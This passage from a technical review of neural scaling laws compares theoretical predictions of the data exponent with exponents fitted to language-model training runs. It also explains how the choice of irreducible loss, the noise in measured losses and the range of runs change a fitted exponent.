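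However, the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and a tighter bound is possible for noiseless labels. If a learner copies the label of the nearest training example, which is about n^(-1/d) away, its squared error falls as n^(-2s/d). With d = 15 and s = 1, that is an exponent of 0.133 instead of 0.118. The slower rate is correct for noisy labels, such as the next token in a text, but the theorem does not cover noisy labels. It is also about squared error. Havrilla and Liao sketch an extension to binary classification, assuming that few inputs are close to a 50–50 split, and leave cross-entropy to future work.

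### How smoothness and noise change the exponent

Before this theorem, physicists had reached similar formulas by less formal arguments. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) studied how error depends on model size when data are unlimited. A model with N parameters can set about N values independently, so it can divide a d-dimensional surface into about N cells of side N^(-1/d). If it predicts a constant in each cell, its squared error falls as N^(-2/d). But networks with ReLU units compute piecewise linear functions. If the slope of the true function changes gradually, each linear piece has an error roughly proportional to the square of the cell's side, so the squared error falls as N^(-4/d). These exponents are 2s/d with s = 1 and s = 2. Cross-entropy gives the same exponents when the true distribution is smooth.

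Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower limit on the model-size exponent, and expect equality only when the function has no special structure. For example, if the loss is a sum of separate parts, a network can learn each part with its own subnetwork, and the largest dimension among the parts sets the exponent. Thirty dimensions that split into two independent groups of 15 would give 4/15 instead of 4/30. For GPT-type language models, the fitted model-size exponent of 0.076 corresponds to d = 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured an intrinsic dimension of at least 90. The exponent is therefore above the lower limit, but 4/d is far from accurate as a prediction. They suggest that no single layer may compress the data fully, in which case the measured dimension would be too high.

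Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to data. They call the 1/D decay of a fixed-size model variance-limited, and the usually slower decay of a model of effectively unlimited size resolution-limited. Only resolution-limited exponents depend on d. The same distinction applies when the model grows instead of the data. With a fixed dataset, the excess loss of wide networks falls as 1/m, while with unlimited data the model's size limits how finely it can divide the data surface.

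The derivation of resolution-limited scaling with data assumes that the model fits every training example exactly. With n training examples in d dimensions, the nearest one to a new input is about n^(-1/d) away. The model and the true function agree at that example, so if both have bounded slopes, they differ at the new input by at most a constant times n^(-1/d). This proves that the loss falls with an exponent of at least 1/d. But a smooth loss is flat at its minimum, so it grows as the square of a small difference or a higher power, which raises the minimum exponent to 2/d. If the model is also an accurate piecewise linear approximation of the true function, the exponent is typically at least 4/d.

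With the same intrinsic dimension, these arguments lead to very different data requirements:

| Assumptions | Data exponent | Value for d = 15 | Data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact labels, bounded slopes (proved bound of Bahri and colleagues) | 1/d | 0.067 | 33,000 times |
| Bound of Havrilla and Liao, s = 1 | 2/(2 + d) | 0.118 | 360 times |
| Exact labels, squared error, s = 1 | 2/d | 0.133 | 180 times |
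| Noisy labels, squared error, s = 2 | 4/(4 + d) | 0.211 | 27 times |
| Exact labels, piecewise linear model (estimate of Bahri and colleagues) | 4/d | 0.267 | 13 times |

The exponent therefore depends on the smoothness s as much as on d, and nobody has measured s independently for language. Havrilla and Liao assume s = 1 for their predictions and suggest that better estimates of smoothness could improve them. If s can be anything from 1 to 2, theory and experiment could agree to within a few hundredths because of the choice of s. Noise matters less, but formulas that assume exact labels fit text poorly because the context seldom determines the next token.

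Bahri and colleagues also derived the resolution-limited exponents for linear models, using an assumption about variance instead of geometry. They rank the directions in the model's feature space from highest to lowest variance. If the variance in direction i falls as i^(-(1 + b)), the loss falls as n^(-b) with the amount of data n and as N^(-b) with the number of parameters N. If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, b is proportional to 1/d. But the derivation requires only the power law in variance, which data can have for reasons other than smoothness.

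### Rates for next-token prediction

All of these results concern regression from a vector to a number. Kong and colleagues instead prove a bound for predicting the next token in a document. They start from a probabilistic model of text. Each token has two unknown vectors, one for its general linguistic role and one for its topic or context. The probability of a candidate next token is proportional to the exponential of a score, which is the sum of two terms:

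- A linguistic function g turns the linguistic vectors of the last r₁ tokens into a single vector. The first term is the inner product of that vector with the candidate's linguistic vector. The function g is the same in every document.
- A context function h does the same with the context vectors of the last r₂ tokens. Each document has its own h, drawn at random.

The two terms capture different regularities. In almost any English document, "to" is likely to follow "looking forward", and a model can learn this from the whole corpus. Whether "coffee" or "blood test" follows "she ordered a" depends on the document, so the model has to infer it from the preceding text.

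The second task would be hopeless without further assumptions. The classical method is to count what followed each earlier occurrence of the same r tokens. With a vocabulary of W tokens, a given sequence of r tokens occurs about T/W^r times in a document of T tokens. For W = 50,257 and r = 2, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, so most never occur in a document of a thousand tokens. Kong and colleagues therefore assume that g and h are smooth, with smoothness s₁ and s₂ ≤ 1, so that contexts with similar vectors get similar predictions.

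In their construction, an attention layer uses this similarity by comparing the current context with every earlier context in the document and averaging the vectors of the tokens that came next, with more weight on closer matches. Statisticians call this a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Accepting looser matches gives more examples to average but makes them less relevant, the same trade-off as in choosing the grid's cell size.

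Let k₁ and k₂ be the lengths of the two kinds of vectors, and let n be the number of training documents. Corollary 2 bounds the expected excess cross-entropy, up to constants and logarithms, by the sum

W/n + n^(-2s₁/(2s₁ + k₁r₁)) + T^(-2s₂/(2s₂ + (k₂ − 1)r₂)) + W^(-2s₂/(k₂ − 1))

The first term is the error from learning the token vectors. For the 20.3 million documents in Kaplan and colleagues' corpus and a vocabulary of 50,257, W/n is only 0.0025. The second term is the error from learning g, which falls at the classical rate for an input with k₁r₁ dimensions. This rate is therefore slow if the vectors are long or g depends on many tokens. With ten numbers per token and a window of five tokens, the exponent is 2/52, or 0.038, for s₁ = 1. Kong and colleagues point out that assuming g is defined on a low-dimensional manifold, or is built from simple parts, would improve the rate.

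The third term is the error from learning the document's own context function. It falls with the length T of the document and does not depend on the number of documents. The dimension is (k₂ − 1)r₂ because the context vectors all have length 1, which removes one degree of freedom. The last term comes from the gaps that a finite vocabulary leaves between the vectors, and it becomes negligible once W is at least about T^(1/r₂). A larger vocabulary reduces this error but increases another.

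If this model of text is roughly right, the data exponent α depends on whether the dataset grows by adding documents or by lengthening them. The number of training tokens D is n times T, and adding documents shrinks only the first two terms of the bound, while lengthening them shrinks only the third. In an experiment with a fixed context length, the third term is constant, so a fit of E + B·D^(-α) would include it in the irreducible loss E, although longer contexts could reduce it.

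The bound applies only to predicting the last token in each document. Real training uses every position, and it remains open whether g can then be learned faster. No matching lower bound is known for transformers on this language, so the four terms are upper limits and not forecasts of a learning curve. As in the work of Havrilla and Liao, the model's width hardly has to grow. It grows only as a power of log n, log W and log T, while the hidden layers between the attention layers grow as a power of n.

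### Power laws from rare features

A power law does not require any notion of nearness between inputs. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a learner that only memorizes. Each example contains one feature, such as a word, and each feature has one correct label. The learner recalls the label if it has seen the feature before, and otherwise makes an error. If feature i has probability θ_i, the chance that it is missing from n examples is (1 − θ_i)^n, so the expected error is

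Σ θ_i·(1 − θ_i)^n

Each feature's term in the error decays exponentially with the number of examples, but the terms for rarer features decay later. Suppose the probability of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(-(1 + z)) for some z > 0, which is a form of Zipf's law. After n examples, the learner has probably seen every feature with a probability above 1/n, that is, the features up to rank n^(1/(1 + z)) or so. The features beyond rank i have a total probability of about i^(-z), so substituting this rank for i gives an error of about n^(-z/(1 + z)).

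The data exponent is therefore z/(1 + z). It is 0.5 for z = 1 and 0.091 for z = 0.1, and Hutter recovered both values in simulations. The exponents fitted to language models, 0.28 and 0.37, correspond to z = 0.39 and z = 0.59. The class of all labelings has an infinite VC dimension here, so the classical minimax formula gives no guarantee. The learning curve is still regular for each value of z.

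The error follows a power law slower than 1/n only if the distribution of features has a heavy tail. With m equally common features, the error falls exponentially, as e^(-n/m). If the feature probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n. Noisy labels add a term of order 1/n for squared error or cross-entropy, but they don't change the exponent of a slower power law. Hutter infers that exponents below 1/2 require data of unbounded complexity, because a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters normally gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1.

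Word frequencies, the obvious candidate for θ, do not give the right exponent. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank, so z is about 0 and so is the predicted exponent. This pattern cannot hold for infinitely many words, because the probabilities would not have a finite sum. For the first 20,469 words of a book, Hutter found that a power law fitted the learning curve fairly well at moderate n, but the error eventually fell faster because the text contained a finite number of different words. If a Zipf law explains the scaling of language models, the features must be something other than single words, with frequencies that fall off more steeply. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, and does not know whether the relation between z and the exponent holds outside it.

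*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the features are pieces of knowledge and skill, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the i-th quantum helps with a fraction of tokens proportional to i^(-(1 + z)), the excess loss after j quanta is proportional to j^(-z). When every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, j is proportional to N, and the model-size exponent is z. Michaud and colleagues assume that learning a quantum takes a threshold number of examples that use it, whereas in Hutter's model one example is enough. The threshold makes the curve less noisy but does not change the data exponent, which is again z/(1 + z).

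The quantization model gives the same exponent for a single pass over the data if the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. This assumption is less secure. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts model-size exponents well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative "Domino" model in which the two exponents are equal, and notes that this seems closer to published results.

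The quantization model and the manifold theory of Havrilla and Liao both predict that the data exponent equals a/(1 + a), where a is the model-size exponent. They agree because both describe a learner that adds pieces until the next one would reduce the error by less than about 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If the error after j pieces is j^(-a), the next piece removes about j^(-(1 + a)), so the learner stops at j = n^(1/(1 + a)) with an error of n^(-a/(1 + a)). The exponent a is 2s/d in the manifold theory and z in the quantization model. An intrinsic dimension of 15 with s = 1 therefore gives the same learning curve as quanta with z = 0.133.

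Comparing fitted exponents therefore cannot show which theory is right. It can only test the relation the theories share between the model-size and data exponents, and the match is approximate. In the published Chinchilla fit, the model-size exponent a is 0.34, which predicts a data exponent of 0.25, but the fitted value was 0.28. Kaplan and colleagues' model-size exponent of 0.076 predicts 0.07, but they found 0.095. Bahri and colleagues' theory for exact labels makes the two exponents equal, so it predicts data exponents of 0.34 and 0.076. The Chinchilla value lies between the two predictions, and Kaplan and colleagues' value is above both.

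Telling the theories apart requires measuring d or z directly. Michaud and colleagues tried to measure z. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, the directions in which each token would change the model's weights. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell roughly as rank^(-1.24), compared with the rank^(-1.08) predicted from the Pythia models' model-size exponent of 0.083. They put the uncertainty in the measured power at 0.2 or more. With an uncertainty of 0.2, z could be from 0.04 to 0.44 and the data exponent from 0.04 to 0.31, so the measurement is compatible with most of the exponents in the literature.

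The assumption of separate, all-or-nothing quanta is also doubtful. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes instead of dropping once, and they say their riskiest claim is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Skills may also depend on one another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) extends Hutter's analysis to data from a grammar with several levels, where the learner sees only the lowest level and must infer the others from correlations. If the grammar has v symbols, m equally likely rules for each symbol and L levels, the error follows an S-shaped curve, staying high until the number of examples approaches v·m^L and then dropping. With 32 symbols, 8 rules per symbol and 3 levels, the drop comes at about 16,000 examples. The number of examples a model needs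 to learn a feature of such data therefore depends on the depth of the structure as well as on how often the feature occurs.

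## Data exponents fitted to language-model training runs

The theories of data structure do not determine the exponent's value, so researchers estimate it from training runs. Published values for language models range from about 0.07 to 0.63, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers varied the data and which formula they fitted.

### Curves from a limited dataset

In a data-limited experiment, researchers train a separate model on each of several random subsets of the text, which vary in size. Each model makes as many passes over its subset as needed until the loss on held-out text stops falling (early stopping), and that lowest loss is plotted against the subset's size. Because the number of training steps is not fixed in advance, the curve measures how much a model can learn from a given amount of text, which is also what most theorems about n examples describe.

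A team at Baidu used this design in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time and preceded transformers, on subsets from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus. For each subset they searched for the model size with the lowest held-out loss. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.066, and two quite different recurrent architectures gave almost the same exponent. Models that predicted characters instead of words gave 0.094 and 0.095 with two optimizers. The team concluded that better architectures and optimizers reduce the loss at a given data size but do not change the exponent.

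In their German-to-English translation experiments, the exponent was much larger when the model size was fixed than when it could change with the amount of data. With error measured as the share of wrong tokens, the exponent was 0.36 for a network with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 48 million. Both fits included a constant for the errors that only a larger model could remove. When they used the best model size for each subset of the training data, the exponent was about 0.13.

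Kaplan and colleagues applied the data-limited design to transformers. They trained on subsets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens from WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and measured the loss on 660 million held-out tokens. A full-length run processed 131 billion tokens, nearly 6,000 passes over the smallest subset, so early stopping was essential for that subset. Their fit was L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, which gives 4.05 nats at 22 million tokens and 2.09 nats at 23 billion. The formula has no irreducible-loss term, although they acknowledged that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

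When text repeats, "training tokens" can mean either the distinct tokens or all the tokens processed. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) fits its formulas to the number of distinct tokens. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) likewise trains transformers from scratch on slices of text with a fixed number of tokens. Repeating the same data does not produce a learning curve. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained for ten passes over a single pool of 100 million tokens, so those runs measure the benefit of more computation rather than more text.

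### Curves from a single pass

Most newer fits come from runs that use each piece of text about once. The number of tokens then equals the number of steps times the batch size, the amount of text processed in each step. Since every batch is new to the model, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, so the Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the training loss, smoothed over ten steps. Almost all the text in that study was new. At its sampling proportions, even a run of 500 billion tokens repeats only Wikipedia, which makes up about 1% of the mixture and is used 1.2 times.

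One long run cannot supply the whole curve of loss against D because the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, follows a schedule tied to the planned end of training. It usually rises briefly, then falls along a cosine curve to a small value. Halfway through, it is still high, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to stop there. The Chinchilla study found that performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. Using losses from the middle of long runs therefore overstates the loss at small D and makes the curve too steep.

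To avoid this, the Chinchilla team trained each model size with four schedule lengths spanning a 16-fold range. They also trained models of many sizes at nine fixed compute budgets. Altogether they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves within training runs, using a learning-rate schedule of fixed length. For a model with effectively unlimited data, they described the loss as the sum of a term for model size and a term that falls with the number of steps. The exponent of the step term was 0.76, eight times their data-limited exponent from the same corpus. The size term is constant for each model, and separating it out raises the exponent of the step term. Measuring the loss before the schedule finishes would also make the curves steeper.

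The Chinchilla team suspected that the learning-rate schedule also explained why the two studies disagreed about the best model size. But *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) points out that the team had shown only that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best balance of model size and data.

A single-pass experiment also has to vary the ratio of tokens to parameters. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, the data term B·D^(-α) becomes B·20^(-α)·N^(-α), which is another power of N. With the Chinchilla exponents, a tenfold increase in N divides the size term by 2.2 and the data term by 1.9, so an error in one term can almost cancel an error in the other. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that the fit becomes unstable as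 the exponents approach each other. The condition number for A and B, which governs how strongly noise in the losses affects them, grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents.

Kricheli and colleagues derived a threshold for how widely the ratio of training tokens to parameters must vary across runs, and found that 11 of 24 published designs met it. The Chinchilla runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Two 2025 designs from open-model projects failed. The OLMo ladder used four ratios between 20 and 200, and DataDecide used only one, 100. Most of the failing designs missed the threshold narrowly, which meant that their fits separate the effects of model size and data only weakly.

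### The Chinchilla fit, step by step

The formula has five constants:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(-a) + B·D^(-α)

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimates them as follows:

1. Record the parameter count N, the token count D and the final loss of every run.
2. Search over log A, log B and log E instead of A, B and E. This keeps the constants positive and brings them to similar sizes.
3. For each run, compute the residual r, the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss. A residual of 0.01 means an error of about 1%.
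4. Convert each residual to a penalty with the Huber loss. The penalty is r²/2 if |r| is at most δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) if it is larger, with δ = 0.001. Large residuals therefore count in proportion to their size, not its square.
5. Add up the penalties and minimize the sum with L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves downhill using the current slope and an estimate of the curvature from recent steps.
6. Repeat the search from 4,500 starting points and keep the best result. The grid has five values each for a, α and log E, and six each for log A and log B.

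The search needs many starting points because it can stop in a local minimum. The choice of δ affects which runs most influence the fit. With δ = 0.001, a residual of 1% incurs about a fifth of the penalty it would under squared error, and the fit treats many low-compute runs as outliers. The Chinchilla team found that larger values of δ made the formula fit the small runs but predict the large ones poorly.

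The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and α = 0.28 (about 0.285 before rounding). For the Chinchilla model itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a size term of 0.08 nats and a data term of 0.16 nats. E makes up the remaining 87% of the predicted loss, so α describes how only a small part of the loss changes with more data.

Later researchers kept most of this procedure. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) compares L-BFGS and the Huber loss with a standard SciPy routine and squared error, starting both from the Chinchilla grid. L-BFGS with the Huber loss had an error about 15% lower on one set of held-out runs, and the two methods were nearly equal on another. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published Chinchilla constants do not adequately describe the losses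 reconstructed from the original study's plots.

### A separate exponent for each model size

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) tests whether one α fits every model size, using 245 reconstructed Chinchilla runs, leaving out the five with the highest losses. Its fit of the five-constant formula gives α = 0.37 and E = 1.82. It then fits E + B·D^(-α) to each model size separately, so that all three constants can change with N.

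The exponents fitted separately to each model size mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. After Barkeshli and colleagues removed two extreme values, the mean was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.085 across sizes. The average squared error of the separate fits was about one-sixth that of the joint formula, which is unsurprising because they have three constants per model size instead of five in total. A fairer test used runs held out from the fit. On those runs, a small neural network with no assumed formula had about half the squared error of the joint formula. The joint formula therefore misses some regular structure in the losses, but this test does not show that a varying exponent explains it. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that their exponents are sensitive to the range of data included.

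They also trained their own small language models, making one pass over text from FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models had two layers, widths from 64 to 2,048 and a context of only 100 tokens. The separate fits gave data exponents between 0.48 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.51. The joint additive formula gave 0.50, so the two methods agree for these models, unlike for the Chinchilla runs.

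Other runs used maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates as the width grows. The mean exponent was 0.41 for models with two layers and 0.36 for those with four. These runs also had a shorter context and a smaller batch, so it is unclear which change lowered the exponent. Still, the exponent can change by 0.1 or more while the source of the text stays the same. No theory based only on the data's dimension or word frequencies predicts this change.

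Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, regardless of the data. They expect an exponent of one third for training time, which follows from the softmax function. Barkeshli and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, so their token counts are proportional to training steps and allow a rough test of this prediction. Their exponents of 0.36 and 0.41 are within one standard deviation of one third, but 0.51 is far above it, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Very shallow models may not have reached the regime that Liu and Gore describe, but if they have, the exponent is not universal.

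Chen and colleagues also found that exponents can change with the architecture, contrary to what the Baidu team concluded from recurrent networks. They increased a transformer's depth during training and compared it with an ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times as much computation as the grown one to reach the same loss at 10^20 operations, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21. A change in B alone would have left this ratio constant. However, they fitted the exponent for computation, which in the Chinchilla formula is a·α/(a + α), so it could rise because of a, α or both.

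### The Skaling law

The additive formula also implies that doubling a model's parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on 10 billion tokens or 10 trillion. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this with Farseer, a published grid of 404 runs. Around each run, they fitted a small polynomial to the neighbouring losses and estimated how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of data. Under any additive formula, that change is zero. The estimates differed from zero across the grid and mostly showed that larger models benefit more from additional data.

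Videau and colleagues therefore added a sixth constant, k, which couples model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + (A·N^(-p) + B·D^(-q))^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. With E = 0, q = 1 and k = 0.095 it is the joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues. For any other k, the data exponent depends on which term inside the brackets is larger:

- In a model of unlimited size, the size term vanishes and the excess loss is B^k·D^(-kq). The data exponent is α = kq.
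- In a model of fixed size with plenty of data, the size term S = A·N^(-p) dominates. The bracket is then approximately S^k + k·S^(k−1)·B·D^(-q). The first part does not depend on D and joins the irreducible loss, so the data exponent is α = q.

The fitted values of k were below 1, which makes the exponent larger at fixed model size than for an unlimited model. On Farseer, the additive formula gave α = 0.24, while the Skaling law gave q = 0.39 and k = 0.41, so its exponent is 0.39 at fixed size and 0.16 for an unlimited model. Videau and colleagues also trained their own grid, SK-Grid, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. On SK-Grid, the additive formula gave an exponent of 0.31, while the Skaling law gave 0.63 at fixed size and 0.20 for an unlimited model.

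The additive exponent lies between the other two on both grids, as expected if it averages over runs of both kinds. With the SK-Grid constants, the two terms in the brackets are equal at roughly 4 billion tokens for the smallest model, which has 134 million parameters. Its runs range from 0.3 to 316 billion tokens, so they fall on both sides of that point. The Baidu translation results show the same pattern, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 for two models of fixed size and about 0.13 when the model could grow.

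The new formula predicts losses better on both grids. On SK-Grid, it reduced the average error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On Farseer, it reduced the error from 2.0% to 0.9% for runs with more data than any in the fit, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% for the largest runs. On the reconstructed Chinchilla losses, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues suggest that poorly tuned training settings can hide part of the interaction, so the difference between datasets may partly reflect how the teams trained their models.

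The exponent for an unlimited model is less certain than the accuracy of the predictions suggests. A small k and a large E both flatten the loss curve at large scale, and no run was long enough to separate their effects. Fitting the Skaling law to Farseer gave an E of only 0.03 nats, compared with 0.45 for the additive formula, but Videau and colleagues do not interpret this as a true floor near zero. If the true floor is higher, the fitted k and the exponent of 0.16 are probably too low.

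Even so, the fits allow a rough check of the relation α = a/(1 + a), which the manifold and quantization theories share. With unlimited data, the model-size exponent a equals kp, or 0.13 on Farseer and 0.23 on SK-Grid. The relation predicts data exponents of 0.12 for Farseer and 0.18 for SK-Grid, compared with fitted values of 0.16 and 0.20. SK-Grid agrees within the uncertainty of the fit, while Farseer agrees less well. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* builds the same relation into a formula based on the quantization model. In the notation used here, that formula sets p = 1, well above the fitted values of 0.32 and 0.73. A softer version in the same paper leaves p free and is the Skaling law with this relation imposed.

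### Published exponents and the theoretical ranges

Theories of fixed-size models predict exponents from 1/2 to 1, while the manifold bound for growing models gives 0.118 if text has an intrinsic dimension of 15 and smoothness s = 1. The fits closest to 0.118 omit an irreducible-loss term, so their exponents describe the total loss, and their agreement with the bound is weak evidence for the theory. The additive fits give exponents between the two predictions, as would an average over fixed-size and growing-model behavior. The Skaling law separates those cases, and its fixed-size exponent is 0.63 on SK-Grid, which is within the predicted range, but only 0.39 on Farseer. The exponents for models of unlimited size are above 0.118 but within the range of 0.067 to 0.267 that different assumptions about smoothness and noise allow for the same dimension.

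The table leaves out forecasts based on curves of loss against computation at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. These curves have no separate data exponent. According to Videau and colleagues, frontier laboratories rely on them almost exclusively.

| Source and runs | Formula | Data exponent α | Training text | Model sizes | Theoretical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, words | Power law without E | 0.066 | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus | Best size for each subset | Near 0.1 |
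| Same study, characters | Power law without E | 0.094–0.095 | 0.01% to 4% of the same corpus | Best size for each subset | Near 0.1 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Power law without E | 0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | Up to 1.5 billion parameters | Near 0.1 |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | Additive | 0.28 | 5 to 500 billion tokens | 70 million to 16 billion | Between the ranges |
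| Barkeshli and colleagues, Chinchilla runs | Additive | 0.37 | 0.2 to 318 billion tokens | 57 million to 16 billion | Between the ranges |
| Same runs | Separate fit for each size | 0.3–0.6, mean 0.41 | 0.2 to 318 billion tokens | 57 million to 16 billion | Mostly below 1/2 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, own models | Separate fit for each size | 0.48–0.55, mean 0.51 | One pass over FineWeb-edu text | 2 layers, 0.1 to 100 million | Lower edge of 1/2 to 1 |
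| Same team, maximal update parameterization | Separate fit for each size | Mean 0.41 and 0.36 | One pass over FineWeb-edu text | 2 and 4 layers | Below 1/2 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | Additive | 0.24 | 1 to 512 billion tokens | 100 million to 6.4 billion | Between the ranges |
| Same runs | Skaling, fixed size | 0.39 | 1 to 512 billion tokens | 100 million to 6.4 billion | Below 1/2 |
| Same runs | Skaling, unlimited size | 0.16 | 1 to 512 billion tokens | Extrapolated | Somewhat above 0.1 |
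| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | Additive | 0.31 | 0.3 to 316 billion tokens | 134 million to 4.9 billion | Between the ranges |
| Same runs | Skaling, fixed size | 0.63 | 0.3 to 316 billion tokens | 134 million to 4.9 billion | Within 1/2 to 1 |
| Same runs | Skaling, unlimited size | 0.20 | 0.3 to 316 billion tokens | Extrapolated | Somewhat above 0.1 |

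## How noise, few runs and fitting choices move an exponent

Differences in training and in the fitted formula explain part of the spread in published data exponents. But the Chinchilla values of 0.28 and 0.37 come from the same family of runs and the same formula, so some of the spread must come from how researchers fit the exponent to the measured losses. The irreducible loss E matters a great deal in that fit, because a wrong value changes the exponent even if every measured loss is exact.

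### The effect of a wrong irreducible loss

On log-log axes, the slope of the raw loss is α times the share of excess loss in the total. With the Chinchilla constants before rounding (E = 1.693, B = 410.7 and α = 0.285), a model so large that its size adds no loss has a loss of 2.81 nats at a billion tokens and 2.00 nats at 100 billion. The excess loss falls by a factor of 3.7, but the total falls by only 1.4. A pure power law through the two totals has an exponent of ln(1.41)/ln(100), or 0.075, about a quarter of α.

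Subtracting a slightly wrong E also distorts the exponent. The true curve is the same in every row of this table:

| Value subtracted as E | Excess loss at 1 billion tokens | Excess loss at 100 billion tokens | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.81 | 2.00 | 0.075 |
| 1.6 | 1.21 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1.693 (correct) | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| 1.8 | 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

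An error of 0.1 nats is 5% of the total loss at 100 billion tokens but a third of the excess loss. Setting E to 1.9 makes the exponent look like 1/2, the value that theories of fixed-size models predict for noisy problems.

Researchers can in principle detect a wrong value of E by plotting the excess loss on log-log axes, because only the correct E gives a straight line. But the bend is slight. With E = 1.8, a line through the two ends misses the loss at 10 billion tokens by 1.3%, and with E = 1.6 by 0.8%. Researchers can see this bend only if their losses are accurate to well under 1%.

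Kaplan and colleagues fitted their data curve without E, the irreducible loss. Subtracting 1 nat from the curve's losses raises the exponent from 0.095 to 0.15, and subtracting 1.69 nats raises it to 0.25. The correct value of E for their corpus and tokenizer is unknown.

Barkeshli and colleagues showed the effect on real losses by fitting loss L against model size for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without an irreducible term E. Including the term nearly doubled the model-size exponent and reduced the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They also point out that plotting L − E and drawing a line requires a very accurate E, which usually comes only from fitting the full curve.

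The Pythia result also affects Michaud and colleagues' test of the quantization model, which used an exponent fitted without E. Doubling that exponent changes the predicted sizes of their skill groups from rank^(-1.08) to about rank^(-1.17), closer to the measured rank^(-1.24), although both predictions are within the measurement's uncertainty.

### The standard error of a fitted slope

If E is known, estimating α is an ordinary linear regression of the log excess loss on x = ln D. The standard error of the slope is

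SE(α) = σ / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where σ is the random error in the log excess loss (0.03 for an error of 3%) and x̄ is the average of x over the runs. Suppose six runs are evenly spaced on a log scale from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens. Their x values are 0.92 apart, the sum of squares is 14.8, and 3% noise gives a standard error of 0.03/3.85, or about 0.008. If the same six runs cover only a tenfold range, the standard error doubles to 0.016.

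The smallest and largest runs affect the fitted exponent most. In the hundredfold example, a 3% error in the largest run moves the exponent by 0.005, five times as much as the same error in a run next to the middle.

Errors of 0.008 or 0.016 are too small to explain the difference between 0.28 and 0.37, but estimating E from the same runs makes the errors much larger. Raising E lowers the excess loss at every point, and by a larger percentage where the excess is small. On log-log axes this looks almost the same as a steeper power law, so it is hard to tell a higher E from a larger α using these runs.

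Fitting the irreducible loss E together with the exponent α makes the estimate of α less precise, especially when the range of dataset sizes is narrow. A small error in E shifts the log excess loss in proportion to 1/(L − E). The closer this shift is to a straight line in log dataset size, the harder it is to distinguish from a change in α. If R² is the share of the shift's variation that a straight line reproduces, fitting E jointly multiplies the standard error of α by 1/√(1 − R²). For α = 0.285, the multiplier is 5.4 over a hundredfold range of data (R² = 0.965) and 10.5 over a tenfold range (R² = 0.991).

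| Range of D covered by six runs | Standard error of α, E known | Standard error of α, E fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 100-fold | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.005 | 0.02 |

These values use a linear approximation, which is rough for the largest of them. With a hundredfold range and E fitted, 0.28 and 0.37 are only about two standard errors apart. Either quadrupling the number of runs or extending the range from a hundredfold to a thousandfold halves the standard error.

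An error of 3% in the excess loss is also quite optimistic. At 100 billion tokens in the Chinchilla example, it is 0.009 nats, or less than 0.5% of the total loss. If random error is instead a fixed percentage of the total loss, the percentage error in the excess loss is largest at large D, where the runs constrain E most.

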